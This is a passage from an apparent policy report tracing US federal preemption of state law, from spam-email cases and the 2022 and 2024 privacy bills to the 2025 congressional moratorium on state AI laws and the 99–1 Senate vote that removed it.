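In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics Inc* (2006), the Fourth Circuit held that the federal act preempted the counterclaims under Oklahoma law. "Falsity" can mean mere inaccuracy, but the judges read it alongside "deception" and concluded that Congress meant the kind of wrongful misrepresentation that courts had long punished. They also reasoned, on practical grounds, that the strictest state's rule would govern everyone because a sender cannot tell which state a recipient lives in. An exception that allowed this, they wrote, would "virtually swallow the preemption clause itself".

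In *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit followed that reasoning. James Gordon, who collected spam to sue over it, brought a claim under a Washington State law that barred senders from misrepresenting or obscuring a message's origin. He complained that addresses such as "CriminalJustice@vm-mail.com" hid the sender's identity. The court held that the federal act overrode his claim, because the addresses were properly registered and Gordon admitted that they had not misled him.

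Both courts read the exception narrowly even though they started from a presumption against displacing state law. That presumption has not applied in express preemption cases since 2016.

Washington's rule on subject lines has done better. In *Ma v. Nike, Inc* (2026), in the Western District of Washington, the plaintiff had received an email with the subject line "2 days only: Save up to 50%", and Nike then extended the sale. Nike argued that the exception covers only traditional fraud, which requires a victim who relied on the lie and lost something as a result. Judge James Robart disagreed, noting that Congress used the word "fraud" in the next subsection and could have used it here. Nike's alleged conduct was also easier to condemn than the use of an old return address, because the plaintiff alleged that the company had planned to extend its sales from the start.

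Companies had a strong motive to press this defense. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State's Commercial Electronic Mail Act* (2026) describes a surge of class actions after the state's supreme court ruled in April 2025 that the law covers any false statement of fact in a subject line. Plaintiffs could recover $500 a message without proving harm.

By the end of June 2026, every federal court to rule on the preemption defense had rejected it, but no appeals court had decided the question, according to Arnold & Porter's *Washington State's CEMA Amendment* (2026). Washington's legislature had meanwhile narrowed the law, giving companies much of what the courts had refused them. It cut damages to $100, and the amended law requires plaintiffs to show that the sender knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the subject line was misleading. The new knowledge test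 uses almost the same words as the federal act.

### The 2022 privacy bill and its sixteen exemptions

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have given the country its first general consumer privacy law. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed and let people see and delete the data companies held about them. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, settled a dispute that had blocked earlier bills. Republicans got preemption of state privacy laws, and Democrats got a limited right for individuals to sue, starting two years after the act took effect.

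The committee approved the bill on 20 July 2022 by 53 votes to 2. Its preemption clause applied to state laws "covered by the provisions" of the act, with sixteen listed exemptions.

Several exemptions protected broad bodies of law that a privacy statute might accidentally disturb: consumer protection, civil rights, contract and tort law, and criminal law. Others covered records with their own regulators or interest groups, including those of employees, students, patients, borrowers and library users. The sponsors also spared state rules on data breaches, wiretapping, facial recognition, telemarketing, stalking, intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

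Even the broad exemptions had limits. The one for general consumer-protection law, for example, barred plaintiffs from using a breach of the federal act as an element of a state claim. This kept them from using state consumer law to get around the restrictions on private lawsuits.

Two exemptions named particular statutes. One covered Illinois's genetic privacy law and its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without written consent. The biometric law was expensive for companies such as Facebook, which had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it. But Illinois had an advantage in the negotiations because one of its representatives, Jan Schakowsky, co-sponsored the bill and chaired the subcommittee that worked on it.

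The other exemption covered only the section of California's Civil Code that lets people sue after a data breach. That section is part of the country's first comprehensive consumer privacy law, which California passed in 2018 and its voters strengthened by ballot initiative in 2020. The federal bill would have displaced most of the rest of the law, including Californians' right to stop companies from selling their data. The committee's version would have let the state's new privacy agency enforce the federal act but not write stricter rules of its own.

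California officials wanted the federal bill to set a minimum that states could exceed. The state's 2020 initiative let the legislature amend the privacy law only in ways that furthered its purpose, a guarantee against weakening that a federal statute could not offer. The board of the state's privacy agency voted to oppose the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom also objected. In committee, Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed letting states pass stronger laws, but the proposal lost by a wide margin. She and Nanette Barragán, another California Democrat, cast the only two committee votes against the bill.

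Supporters replied that the bill was stronger than California's law on several points, such as in banning discriminatory uses of data. They had a good case on the 2022 text, but this did not answer the objection that California could never go further than the bill, whatever companies later did with personal data.

The committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a San Franciscan, kept it off the floor. On 1 September she said that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's laws and that negotiations would continue. California's objection was enough to stop the bill in the House, which never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, might also have blocked it because she thought its enforcement provisions too weak.

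### The 2024 bill and its cancelled markup

In April 2024, McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired the House committee, and Cantwell released a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. Cantwell had been the most important Senate critic of the 2022 bill, and a stronger right for individuals to sue helped win her over. The draft again spared a long list of state laws, but it also declared that its purpose was a uniform national standard. Judges could have used that declaration to read the exemptions narrowly, as the Fourth Circuit had done with the exemption in the federal spam law.

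The new draft dropped the exemption for Illinois's biometric law. People in the state would instead have sued under the federal act and collected the damages that Illinois law had set as of 1 January 2024. The draft treated California's data-breach section similarly. This kept the damages that made the two laws effective but took away the states' power to change them. Illinois changed its law that August so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation, and a federal act with the January date could have preserved damages that the state had since reduced.

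California's privacy agency opposed this draft too, and state attorneys general again asked for a floor, but the bill failed for other reasons. In June the sponsors removed its civil rights protections and rules on algorithms to try to win over Republicans, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected, chiefly to private lawsuits. On 27 June the committee cancelled the markup session, at which members would have amended and voted on the bill, minutes before it was due to start. The sponsors had spent two years adjusting which state laws the bill would spare, but the two parties still disagreed about who could enforce the federal law.

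### What a list of exemptions buys

A bill's sponsors lose little by exempting state laws that its supporters never meant to remove. Few technology companies wanted a privacy bill in order to escape state rules on library records, so the sponsors gained goodwill by sparing those rules and gave up almost nothing. This helps to explain the 53 votes.

California's law was different because it was the main reason businesses wanted a federal one. Exempting all of it would have left about one in eight Americans under separate rules, and companies would have had little reason to accept new federal duties and lawsuits in return for preemption. Carmakers could accept a California exception in 1967 because they expected to build only one extra kind of car. Technology companies, like the judges in the spam case, feared that the strictest state would in effect set the rules for everyone.

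The sponsors also bargained over exemptions mainly with members of their own committees, but party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. In 2022 the Speaker was from California, the state with the most to lose from preemption. In 2024 the leaders' main objection was about lawsuits, and adding more exemptions could not have resolved it.

Judges who read the exemptions for likeness and spam narrowly relied heavily on Congress's wish for national uniformity, a purpose that every preemption bill shares. In *Hepp* and *Ma v. Nike*, judges gave more weight to the wording of the exemption, and state law fared better. Sponsors can reduce the risk of a narrow reading by defining the exempt subject and stating that the exemption covers state law, as Congress did for sex trafficking.

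Courts also take a long time to settle what vague terms mean. Eleven years passed before an appeals court decided whether "intellectual property" in Section 230 included state law, and courts still disagree. A state relying on an equally vague AI exemption could spend most of a decade defending its law before learning whether the exemption applied.

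## The House moratorium of May 2025 and its exceptions

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Unlike the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024, this first AI preemption proposal offered no new federal rules in exchange for preempting state ones. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill 29 to 24, after rejecting an amendment from Frank Pallone, now its senior Democrat, to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025).

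The sponsors used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. Section 43201 of the U.S. House's *HR 1* therefore begins by providing $500 million for the Commerce Department to replace its old computer systems with commercial AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the committee that the moratorium was a "necessary term and condition" of that spending, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, Zweifel-Keegan interpreted the argument to be that the government could not modernize efficiently if a patchwork of state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI.

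### The ban and its definitions

The moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws. DLA Piper noted that it was unclear whether a state could, after the ten years, penalize companies for what they had done during that period.

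The third category, automated decision systems, is the broadest. It covers any computation based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. Because the definition doesn't require machine learning, a landlord's spreadsheet that scores rental applicants would arguably qualify.

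Brody (2025), in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, argued that the definition, read literally, covers "any meaningful use of a computer". Brody, a civil rights lawyer, was writing to defeat the provision, and a court might well have read the definition more narrowly. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, allowed that judges might limit the ban to laws mainly about AI, but thought this would conflict with its plain words. Haykel judged that the ban might void New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children and Texans' right to opt out of automated profiling, although Congress did not seem to be targeting either.

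### What the exceptions covered

The House text spared four kinds of law:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits, zoning and purchasing for it;
- laws that impose no substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement comes from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way;
- laws that impose no fee or bond on AI, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems;
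- any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty.

The second exception was supposed to preserve ordinary law. A state law that forbids lenders to reject applicants because of their race would pass the test if it bound a bank using an AI model in the same manner as a bank using a paper scorecard. The test is harder to apply to the bans on rent-setting algorithms in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis. The only permitted comparison is with a system that does a comparable job but is neither AI nor an automated decision system, and it is hard to think of one. The broader the definition of an automated decision system, the fewer comparisons remain. Brody pointed out that the test would fail in exactly those parts of modern life that have no equivalent without a computer.

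Brody also objected that the first three exceptions are joined by "and," so a law would arguably have to satisfy all three. On this reading, hardly any civil law would qualify. A state fraud statute would fail the first condition because it does not exist to ease the deployment of AI. A subsidy for AI companies would meet the first condition but could fail the second because it gives AI special treatment.

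Supporters of the moratorium read the list as separate exceptions and thought them sufficient. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the free-market R Street Institute, Frazier and Thierer (2025) argued that states would keep their laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products. If the wording was ambiguous, they argued, courts might apply the presumption against preemption, though they conceded that its use in cases like this is disputed. The Supreme Court had abandoned the presumption for express preemption in 2016. As precedents for the moratorium, they cited Congress's bans on state obstacles to telecommunications services in 1996 and on discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce in 1998, neither of which put a new regulatory regime in place of what it barred.

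Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. They suggested that instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so such a law would still have singled out a protected technology. Two of the moratorium's best-informed defenders proposed wording that its text did not protect, so state legislators would have had trouble finding a safe version.

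Frazier and Thierer were probably right about what the drafters meant, but Brody read the text more accurately. The Senate's later changes support this. On 25 June the office of Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version with an "or" between the exceptions. Brody (2025), in *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues*, acknowledged that this version appeared to let states enforce general laws. The change did not protect laws written specifically about AI, which were the ones states had been passing.

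### Criminal penalties survive, civil remedies do not

The House Rules Committee added the exception for criminal penalties shortly before the House voted, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The U.S. House's *Comparative Print*, which marks the changes between the two versions of the bill, shows the exception as new text, along with the words "limiting, restricting" and "entered into interstate commerce". A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

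House members never voted on the exception by itself. The rule for debate, published on the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 1* (2025) page, treated the revised text as already adopted and allowed no floor amendments. The Rules Committee also rejected an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the moratorium. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

Election deepfakes show how the exception would have worked. Suppose that three weeks before an election, someone publishes an unlabeled AI video of a candidate confessing to taking bribes. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Maria Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, described what three states would allow.

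- In Washington, the candidate could sue the video's sponsor for damages or ask a judge to stop its distribution.
- In Montana, the candidate or the candidate's party could do the same for deepfakes distributed within 60 days of an election, and the state's elections regulator could impose civil penalties.
- In Arizona, whoever made and distributed the video within 90 days of the election would face a civil penalty.

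None of these laws exists to ease the use of AI. All three impose civil liability for failing to label AI-altered media, and the House text named "civil liability" among the requirements it would suspend. None of the provisions Cantwell cited carries a criminal penalty, and she concluded that states could not enforce them. Texas, by contrast, makes it a misdemeanor to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result, and a prosecutor there could have enforced that law under the moratorium.

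The conclusion about the civil laws was likely but not certain. Haykel thought a similar Wisconsin law might fall outside the moratorium because it regulates what AI produces rather than AI itself, and rated its preemption as "possible".

If Cantwell was right, the House would have kept the harshest election laws and suspended the mildest. Texas can jail violators, while most states require only a label. Criminal charges also help the candidate less than a civil suit does. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and might not file charges until after the election, whereas a judge in a civil case can order the video taken down before election day.

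Laws on sexual deepfakes would have been split in the same way. A state could still have prosecuted someone for distributing a fake nude image under a criminal statute, but Cantwell expected the moratorium to block laws that let the person depicted sue. One example was a Washington law on fabricated intimate images, although Cantwell thought a court might consider it neutral enough to survive. Another was California's requirement that social media platforms let people report sexual deepfakes and remove those that qualify. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in the same week as the House vote, also requires platforms to remove such images, but it did not give victims a right to damages.

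The moratorium could also have split a single state law. Virginia had recently made it a crime to use synthetic media for fraud or defamation and had given the people depicted a right to sue. Haykel concluded that the House text would spare the criminal part and possibly void the civil part. Tennessee's ELVIS Act also has criminal and civil parts, and Haykel wrote that its fate might depend on whether a court examined only the 2024 amendments or the whole likeness statute they had updated.

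The exception therefore depended on the penalty a legislature had chosen, regardless of the harm. It had no cut-off date and no list of subjects. As worded, a state could have kept almost any AI rule by making a violation a misdemeanor, so the moratorium would have given states a reason to turn civil rules into crimes.

### Frontier-model bills

When the House voted, no state had a frontier-model law in force. California's governor had vetoed the most ambitious attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, which is not the measure Illinois adopted in 2026, were pending. Frazier and Thierer named both as examples of what the moratorium should prevent. They argued that the bills' reporting requirements and regular external audits might not look burdensome, but that the costs would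 add up, especially for smaller laboratories and startups.

None of the exceptions would have spared these bills. The bills, like the laws states passed later, covered only AI developers, and New York's carried civil rather than criminal penalties. A duty to write and publish a safety plan is also a "documentation" requirement, which the moratorium explicitly listed. Even a neutrally worded bill would have had trouble meeting the comparable-functions test, because no system without AI does what a frontier model does.

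The House bill had no federal substitute either. Its $500 million was for the Commerce Department's own computers, and it imposed no safety duties on AI developers. Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress and federal agencies could still regulate AI during the ten years, and Obernolte hoped the moratorium would not have to last that long. The general laws they relied on, such as product liability and consumer protection, would also have remained, but these mostly apply after someone has suffered harm. Frontier-model bills require developers to assess and disclose dangers beforehand, which no general statute does for AI models. The moratorium would have suspended such state rules for preventing catastrophes, though its exceptions would have preserved lawsuits afterward.

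### The Senate's broadband condition

The moratorium still had to pass the Byrd rule. On 5 June Cruz released a new version that replaced the outright ban with a condition on federal grants (Roll Call, *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*, 2025). The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service. Cruz proposed adding $500 million to it, which states could also spend on AI infrastructure. States that took the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

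Cruz also changed the exceptions, according to the full text in Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). He simplified the exception for generally applicable laws by dropping the comparable-functions test, except for fees, and mentioned "a body of common law" as an example. He removed the exception for criminal penalties.

Two weeks after the House acted to protect state laws on child sexual abuse material, those laws were in doubt again. To be spared, a criminal statute would have had to qualify as generally applicable, which is harder for one that names AI, as California's does. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained that her state could not enforce its protections against "deepfake AI child pornography", according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*.

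Most of the public argument was about how much money was at stake. Cruz called the arrangement an optional $500 million program, which would come to about $10 million a state if shared equally. Critics said the condition applied to all $42.45 billion of BEAD funding.

Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* uses Utah as an example. The federal government had committed $317 million to Utah, which had not yet passed the money on to broadband companies. The draft froze any funds under "this section" for states that did not comply, and "this section" refers to the whole statute that created BEAD. The draft also let the Commerce Department take back money already committed and reissue it with the new condition attached. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. By Cantwell's account, the state could have lost its broadband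 money for enforcing that rule, even if it never asked for any of the new funds.

The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion. It also quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". A program that states could decline could not have done that. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* (2025) accepted that Cruz's June revision applied only to the $500 million, but observed that states might give up a share of that sum to keep regulating AI and would find it much harder to give up a share of $42 billion. If only the new money was at risk, New York could have refused it and kept the RAISE Act, the frontier-model bill its legislature passed that June.

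Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025) reports that on 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule. Axios (2025) reported that the approved text called the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. LawAI saw another procedural problem in the draft, which seemed to let private parties sue to enforce the pause. Private lawsuits are hard to defend as a necessary condition of federal spending. Making the loss of the new funding the only penalty would have solved this problem.

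Despite the earlier ruling, the parliamentarian had told Cruz by 26 June that the pause might break the rules and advised a rewrite, according to the Center for American Progress, which cited Bloomberg. A draft released the next day fixed nearly all the funding problems that the center had identified. The exceptions were still in dispute, and on 29 June Cruz agreed to new ones with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had objected since May that the moratorium would leave her state's artists unprotected.

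## The Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the 99–1 vote, June to July 2025

Blackburn believed that the moratorium would force her state, Tennessee, to stop enforcing its ELVIS Act, but Cruz said on 26 June that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. The text at that point exempted generally applicable laws but did not mention likeness or child safety. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz maintained it would not affect any law not aimed at technology, including intellectual property laws.

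Other Republicans had not yet committed. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said he was waiting to see whether Blackburn and Cruz could find a resolution. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who usually sides with the states, said she would probably stay with Cruz if the moratorium really spared laws like the ELVIS Act. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four Republican votes would be enough to remove the moratorium if every Democrat voted to do so.

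### From two years to five

Blackburn sought a deal with Cruz while campaigning against the moratorium. On 18 June she joined Maria Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington for an online discussion of its dangers. On 25 June she, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky signed a letter asking John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to remove the moratorium from the bill.

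That same week Blackburn privately sent Cruz a counterproposal. Axios (2025), which saw the document, reported that it would have cut the moratorium from ten years to two and exempted existing state AI laws, including the ELVIS Act. It would also have exempted rules on civil torts (wrongs that people can sue over) and laws on children's online safety.

An exemption for existing laws would have helped many states besides Tennessee. It would have protected the election-deepfake laws already in force and, if "existing" included laws enacted but not yet in effect, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It would not have protected any frontier-model laws, because no state had enacted one.

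On 27 June, Blackburn's spokesperson said that she had tried repeatedly to find a solution with Cruz "to no avail" and would offer an amendment to remove the whole provision, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). On 29 June, the senators announced a deal under which the moratorium would last five years and a list of exempt subjects would replace the exemption for existing laws. Blackburn dropped her amendment and said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", as The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported.

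### The exemption text

The Congressional Record prints the deal as amendment 2602. States that accepted a share of the bill's $500 million in new grants would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for five years. They could still have imposed requirements on AI under "a generally applicable law or regulation, such as" one concerning:

- unfair or deceptive business conduct;
- children's safety online;
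- child sexual abuse material;
- the right of publicity (a likeness right);
- a person's name, image, voice or likeness, along with any paperwork needed for enforcement.

The list ended with "a body of common law", meaning law that judges develop through their decisions. The condition that followed required the law to be one "that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

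The words "such as" presented the listed subjects as examples of generally applicable laws. This left it unclear whether the exemption covered a statute on a listed subject that singles out AI, as California's law on child sexual abuse material does. A judge could have concluded that Congress meant to treat every law on that subject as generally applicable, or that it meant to exempt only the laws that actually are.

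Cruz's previous text exempted generally applicable laws no matter how heavily they fell on AI. The amendment would have required even those laws to pass a burden test, which it did not define. "Undue" suggests comparing the burden with what the law achieves, while "disproportionate" suggests comparing the burden on AI with the burden on everything else the law covers. A law that failed on either count would have lost its exemption.

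### The ELVIS Act under the burden condition

At 9:55 on Sunday evening, LawAI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which concluded that the deal would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

The ELVIS Act needed an exemption because the moratorium would otherwise have suspended the civil liability the act imposes on makers of voice-cloning tools. The list of exempt subjects included a person's voice, so the act's exemption depended on whether the burden condition applied to all the listed subjects or only to the last one, common law.

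Because the condition came at the end of a list, it could be read as applying only to the last item, common law. Arnold and Bullock argued that the comma between "common law" and the condition strongly suggested that the condition covered the whole list. They also argued that a condition limited to common law would have had little effect, since common law is general and unlikely to burden AI unusually heavily, whereas a statute like the ELVIS Act easily could. Cantwell's office also thought the condition covered the whole list, but it quoted the clause without the comma, which was some of the best evidence for that reading.

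Arnold and Bullock wrote that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, and that AI companies would bear nearly all of its effect. On that view, the Act's burden is disproportionate and the exemption would not protect it. The privacy group EPIC (2025) reached the same conclusion, reasoning that laws against harms caused by AI necessarily fall mostly on AI.

This step is more debatable than the one about the comma, because the act's ban covers copying by any technology. Tennessee could have argued that the same rule applies to an advertiser who hires an impersonator and one who clones a singer's voice.

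The clause on tools would have been harder to defend. It applies only to tools for copying a "particular, identifiable individual", and only when the distributor knows that the person has not authorized it, according to the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee 2023 HB2091 Chaptered*. Tennessee could have argued that this burden is not *undue*, because a tool built to imitate one singer without permission has few lawful uses. It would have been harder to show that the burden is not *disproportionate*, since hardly any product without AI fits the description. Most likely, a singer could have sued whoever posted a cloned song but not the company that supplied the cloning tool.

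State laws on AI-made child abuse images faced the same test. The House had protected them with its exception for criminal penalties, which Cruz removed in June and the deal did not restore. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) gives the example of a Utah statute that Cruz's text could have preempted, which had just extended the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Under the deal, the statute's subject was on the list of exemptions, but prosecutors in Utah would still have had to contend with the burden condition. Few judges would call a burden on producing such images undue, but a defendant could still have argued that it was, an argument the House text would have ruled out.

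Even a state that won would have had to go to court first. Arnold and Bullock thought any company facing enforcement could probably sue to block it. The amendment did not assign the burden of proof, although many critics assumed the states bore it. Courts can take more than five years to settle what such wording means, as they did with Section 230, so a company could have kept a state law tied up in court for the whole pause without winning.

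The R Street Institute, where the idea of the moratorium originated, rejected this reading. Its article *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the list only clarified an existing exemption, so general laws were safe with or without it. The article accused opponents of trying to scare people with talk of loopholes and predicted that states would instead contort the exception to regulate AI "without calling it such". It also defended keeping the list short, arguing that naming more subjects would have invited every interest group to ask for its own.

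R Street was right that "such as" introduces examples, not a new category, but the article did not explain the purpose of the burden condition. If the deal only restated an existing exemption, Cruz had no reason to attach a new condition to it. Read literally, the amendment named the ELVIS Act but gave it weaker protection than Cruz had said it had three days earlier.

### What the list left out

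The list of exemptions did not include elections. Cantwell's analysis, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* (Senate Commerce Committee), named the civil election-deepfake laws of Washington, Montana and Arizona among those that states could not enforce. A state might have argued that a law letting a candidate sue over a faked video protects the candidate's image and voice, which were on the list. The burden condition would still have been an obstacle, because a duty to label AI-altered media falls mainly on people who use AI.

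Cantwell's analysis suggested that election laws with criminal penalties would survive, as they would have under the House text. Without the criminal exception, Texas's misdemeanor election law was also exposed to preemption.

The list of exemptions also left out algorithmic discrimination. From February 2026, Colorado's law was due to require developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. That law applies only to AI, and nothing on the list resembled it. Cruz seems to have wanted this omission. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), he said the deal protected consumers and creators without giving the left "a backdoor to push their woke social agenda". General civil rights statutes had a better chance of being spared, but the burden condition applied to them as well.

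Frontier-model laws were the least likely to be spared. New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, was no more "generally applicable" under the deal than under the House text, and its burden falls entirely on AI. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, welcomed the deal as a pause on "state AI model development legislation". The industry could accept state rules on cloned voices as long as Congress stopped states from regulating how companies build their models.

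Neither senator appears to have raised frontier models in the talks. The groups most worried about catastrophic risk opposed the entire moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that one of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, paid for advertisements reminding conservatives that politicians including Cruz had warned of AI "going rogue".

### Why the exemptions did not end the opposition

Groups representing the people the exemptions were meant to help rejected them on the first day. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the child-safety language without consulting it. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, more than 130 child-safety and consumer groups argued that states had passed many of these laws to address algorithmic harms, so the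 laws "burden AI systems by design" and would fail the condition for exemption. Songwriters of North America, which represents some of the creators the deal was meant to protect, said it would still strip away the states' freedom to legislate.

Cantwell focused on lawsuits already in court. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta over social media features that they said addicted teenagers, and families were suing TikTok and Snapchat over children's deaths and eating disorders. Recommendation algorithms fit the amendment's definition of an automated decision system, so companies could have argued that applying even an old consumer-protection statute to them was an undue burden. The amendment threatened the attorneys general's cases. The threat to the families' cases was less clear, because the amendment barred states from enforcing their laws and did not mention private plaintiffs.

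Cantwell also used telemarketing to show how little "generally applicable" might cover. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialing machines since 1981. She argued that the state could not have enforced this law because it treats dialing by machine differently from dialing by a person and so is not generally applicable.

The AFL-CIO thought the deal was in one way worse than the ten-year version, because the condition also applied to common-law claims such as negligence and fraud. Arnold and Bullock thought common law was unlikely to fail the test. But companies could have raised the defense in any such case, and plaintiffs would have had to spend time and money answering it whether or not it succeeded.

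State officials had a different objection. They wanted to keep the power to respond to problems that nobody had yet foreseen, which no list of exempt subjects chosen in June 2025 could give them. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, including those of Thune's and Johnson's own states, South Dakota and Louisiana, asked Thune and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to drop the provision. Their letter said it "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", according to Insurance Journal. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the group. The day before, she had written in the *Washington Post* that Congress's slow response to the harms of social media showed how it would handle AI. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming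 99-1 Vote*.

### Why Blackburn withdrew

Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of Monday 30 June, about a day after announcing it. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said Congress should pass federal laws, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which she sponsored, and a privacy law, before blocking state ones. Axios (2025) reported that the objections centered on the burden condition.

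Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published in The Verge, gives a more dramatic account. At eight that morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, and told him the compromise was worse than the original. The two spent the first hour of the show urging listeners to call their senators. Bannon then spoke to Blackburn and, by his own account, told her that his audience would back her if she gave up the deal. By two in the afternoon, technology lobbyists were hearing that she would move to strike the moratorium. At about six Bannon announced on air that she had changed sides, and her office confirmed it two hours later.

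Bannon and Davis had reason to exaggerate their part, and Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. But the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, told Nguyen that the two men's account was basically right, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also reports that the compromise faltered after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office.

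The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute over credit suggests. Bannon and Davis attacked the same wording as LawAI and the child-safety groups, and called the burden condition a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Blackburn had entered the talks to save the ELVIS Act and state child-safety laws, but by Monday afternoon lawyers, songwriters, parents' advocates and conservative activists were all saying that the deal did not save those laws. The wording made the deal hard to defend, and the campaign probably explains why she moved so quickly and felt safe doing so. On the Senate floor she acknowledged "problems with the language" and mentioned the concerns of governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members.

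### Ninety-nine to one

Blackburn filed her own amendment at about nine that evening, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul joined the 47 Democrats, which split the Senate 50 to 50. Then Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them, and the moratorium no longer had a majority. Gross (2025), in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill’s ‘vote-a-rama’*, reported that Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were also expected to vote against it.

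Only President Trump could have won those Republicans back. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement". But Davis had been texting Trump, urging him to stay neutral despite pressure from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Lobbyists expected Trump to endorse the deal publicly at one in the morning, but he never did.

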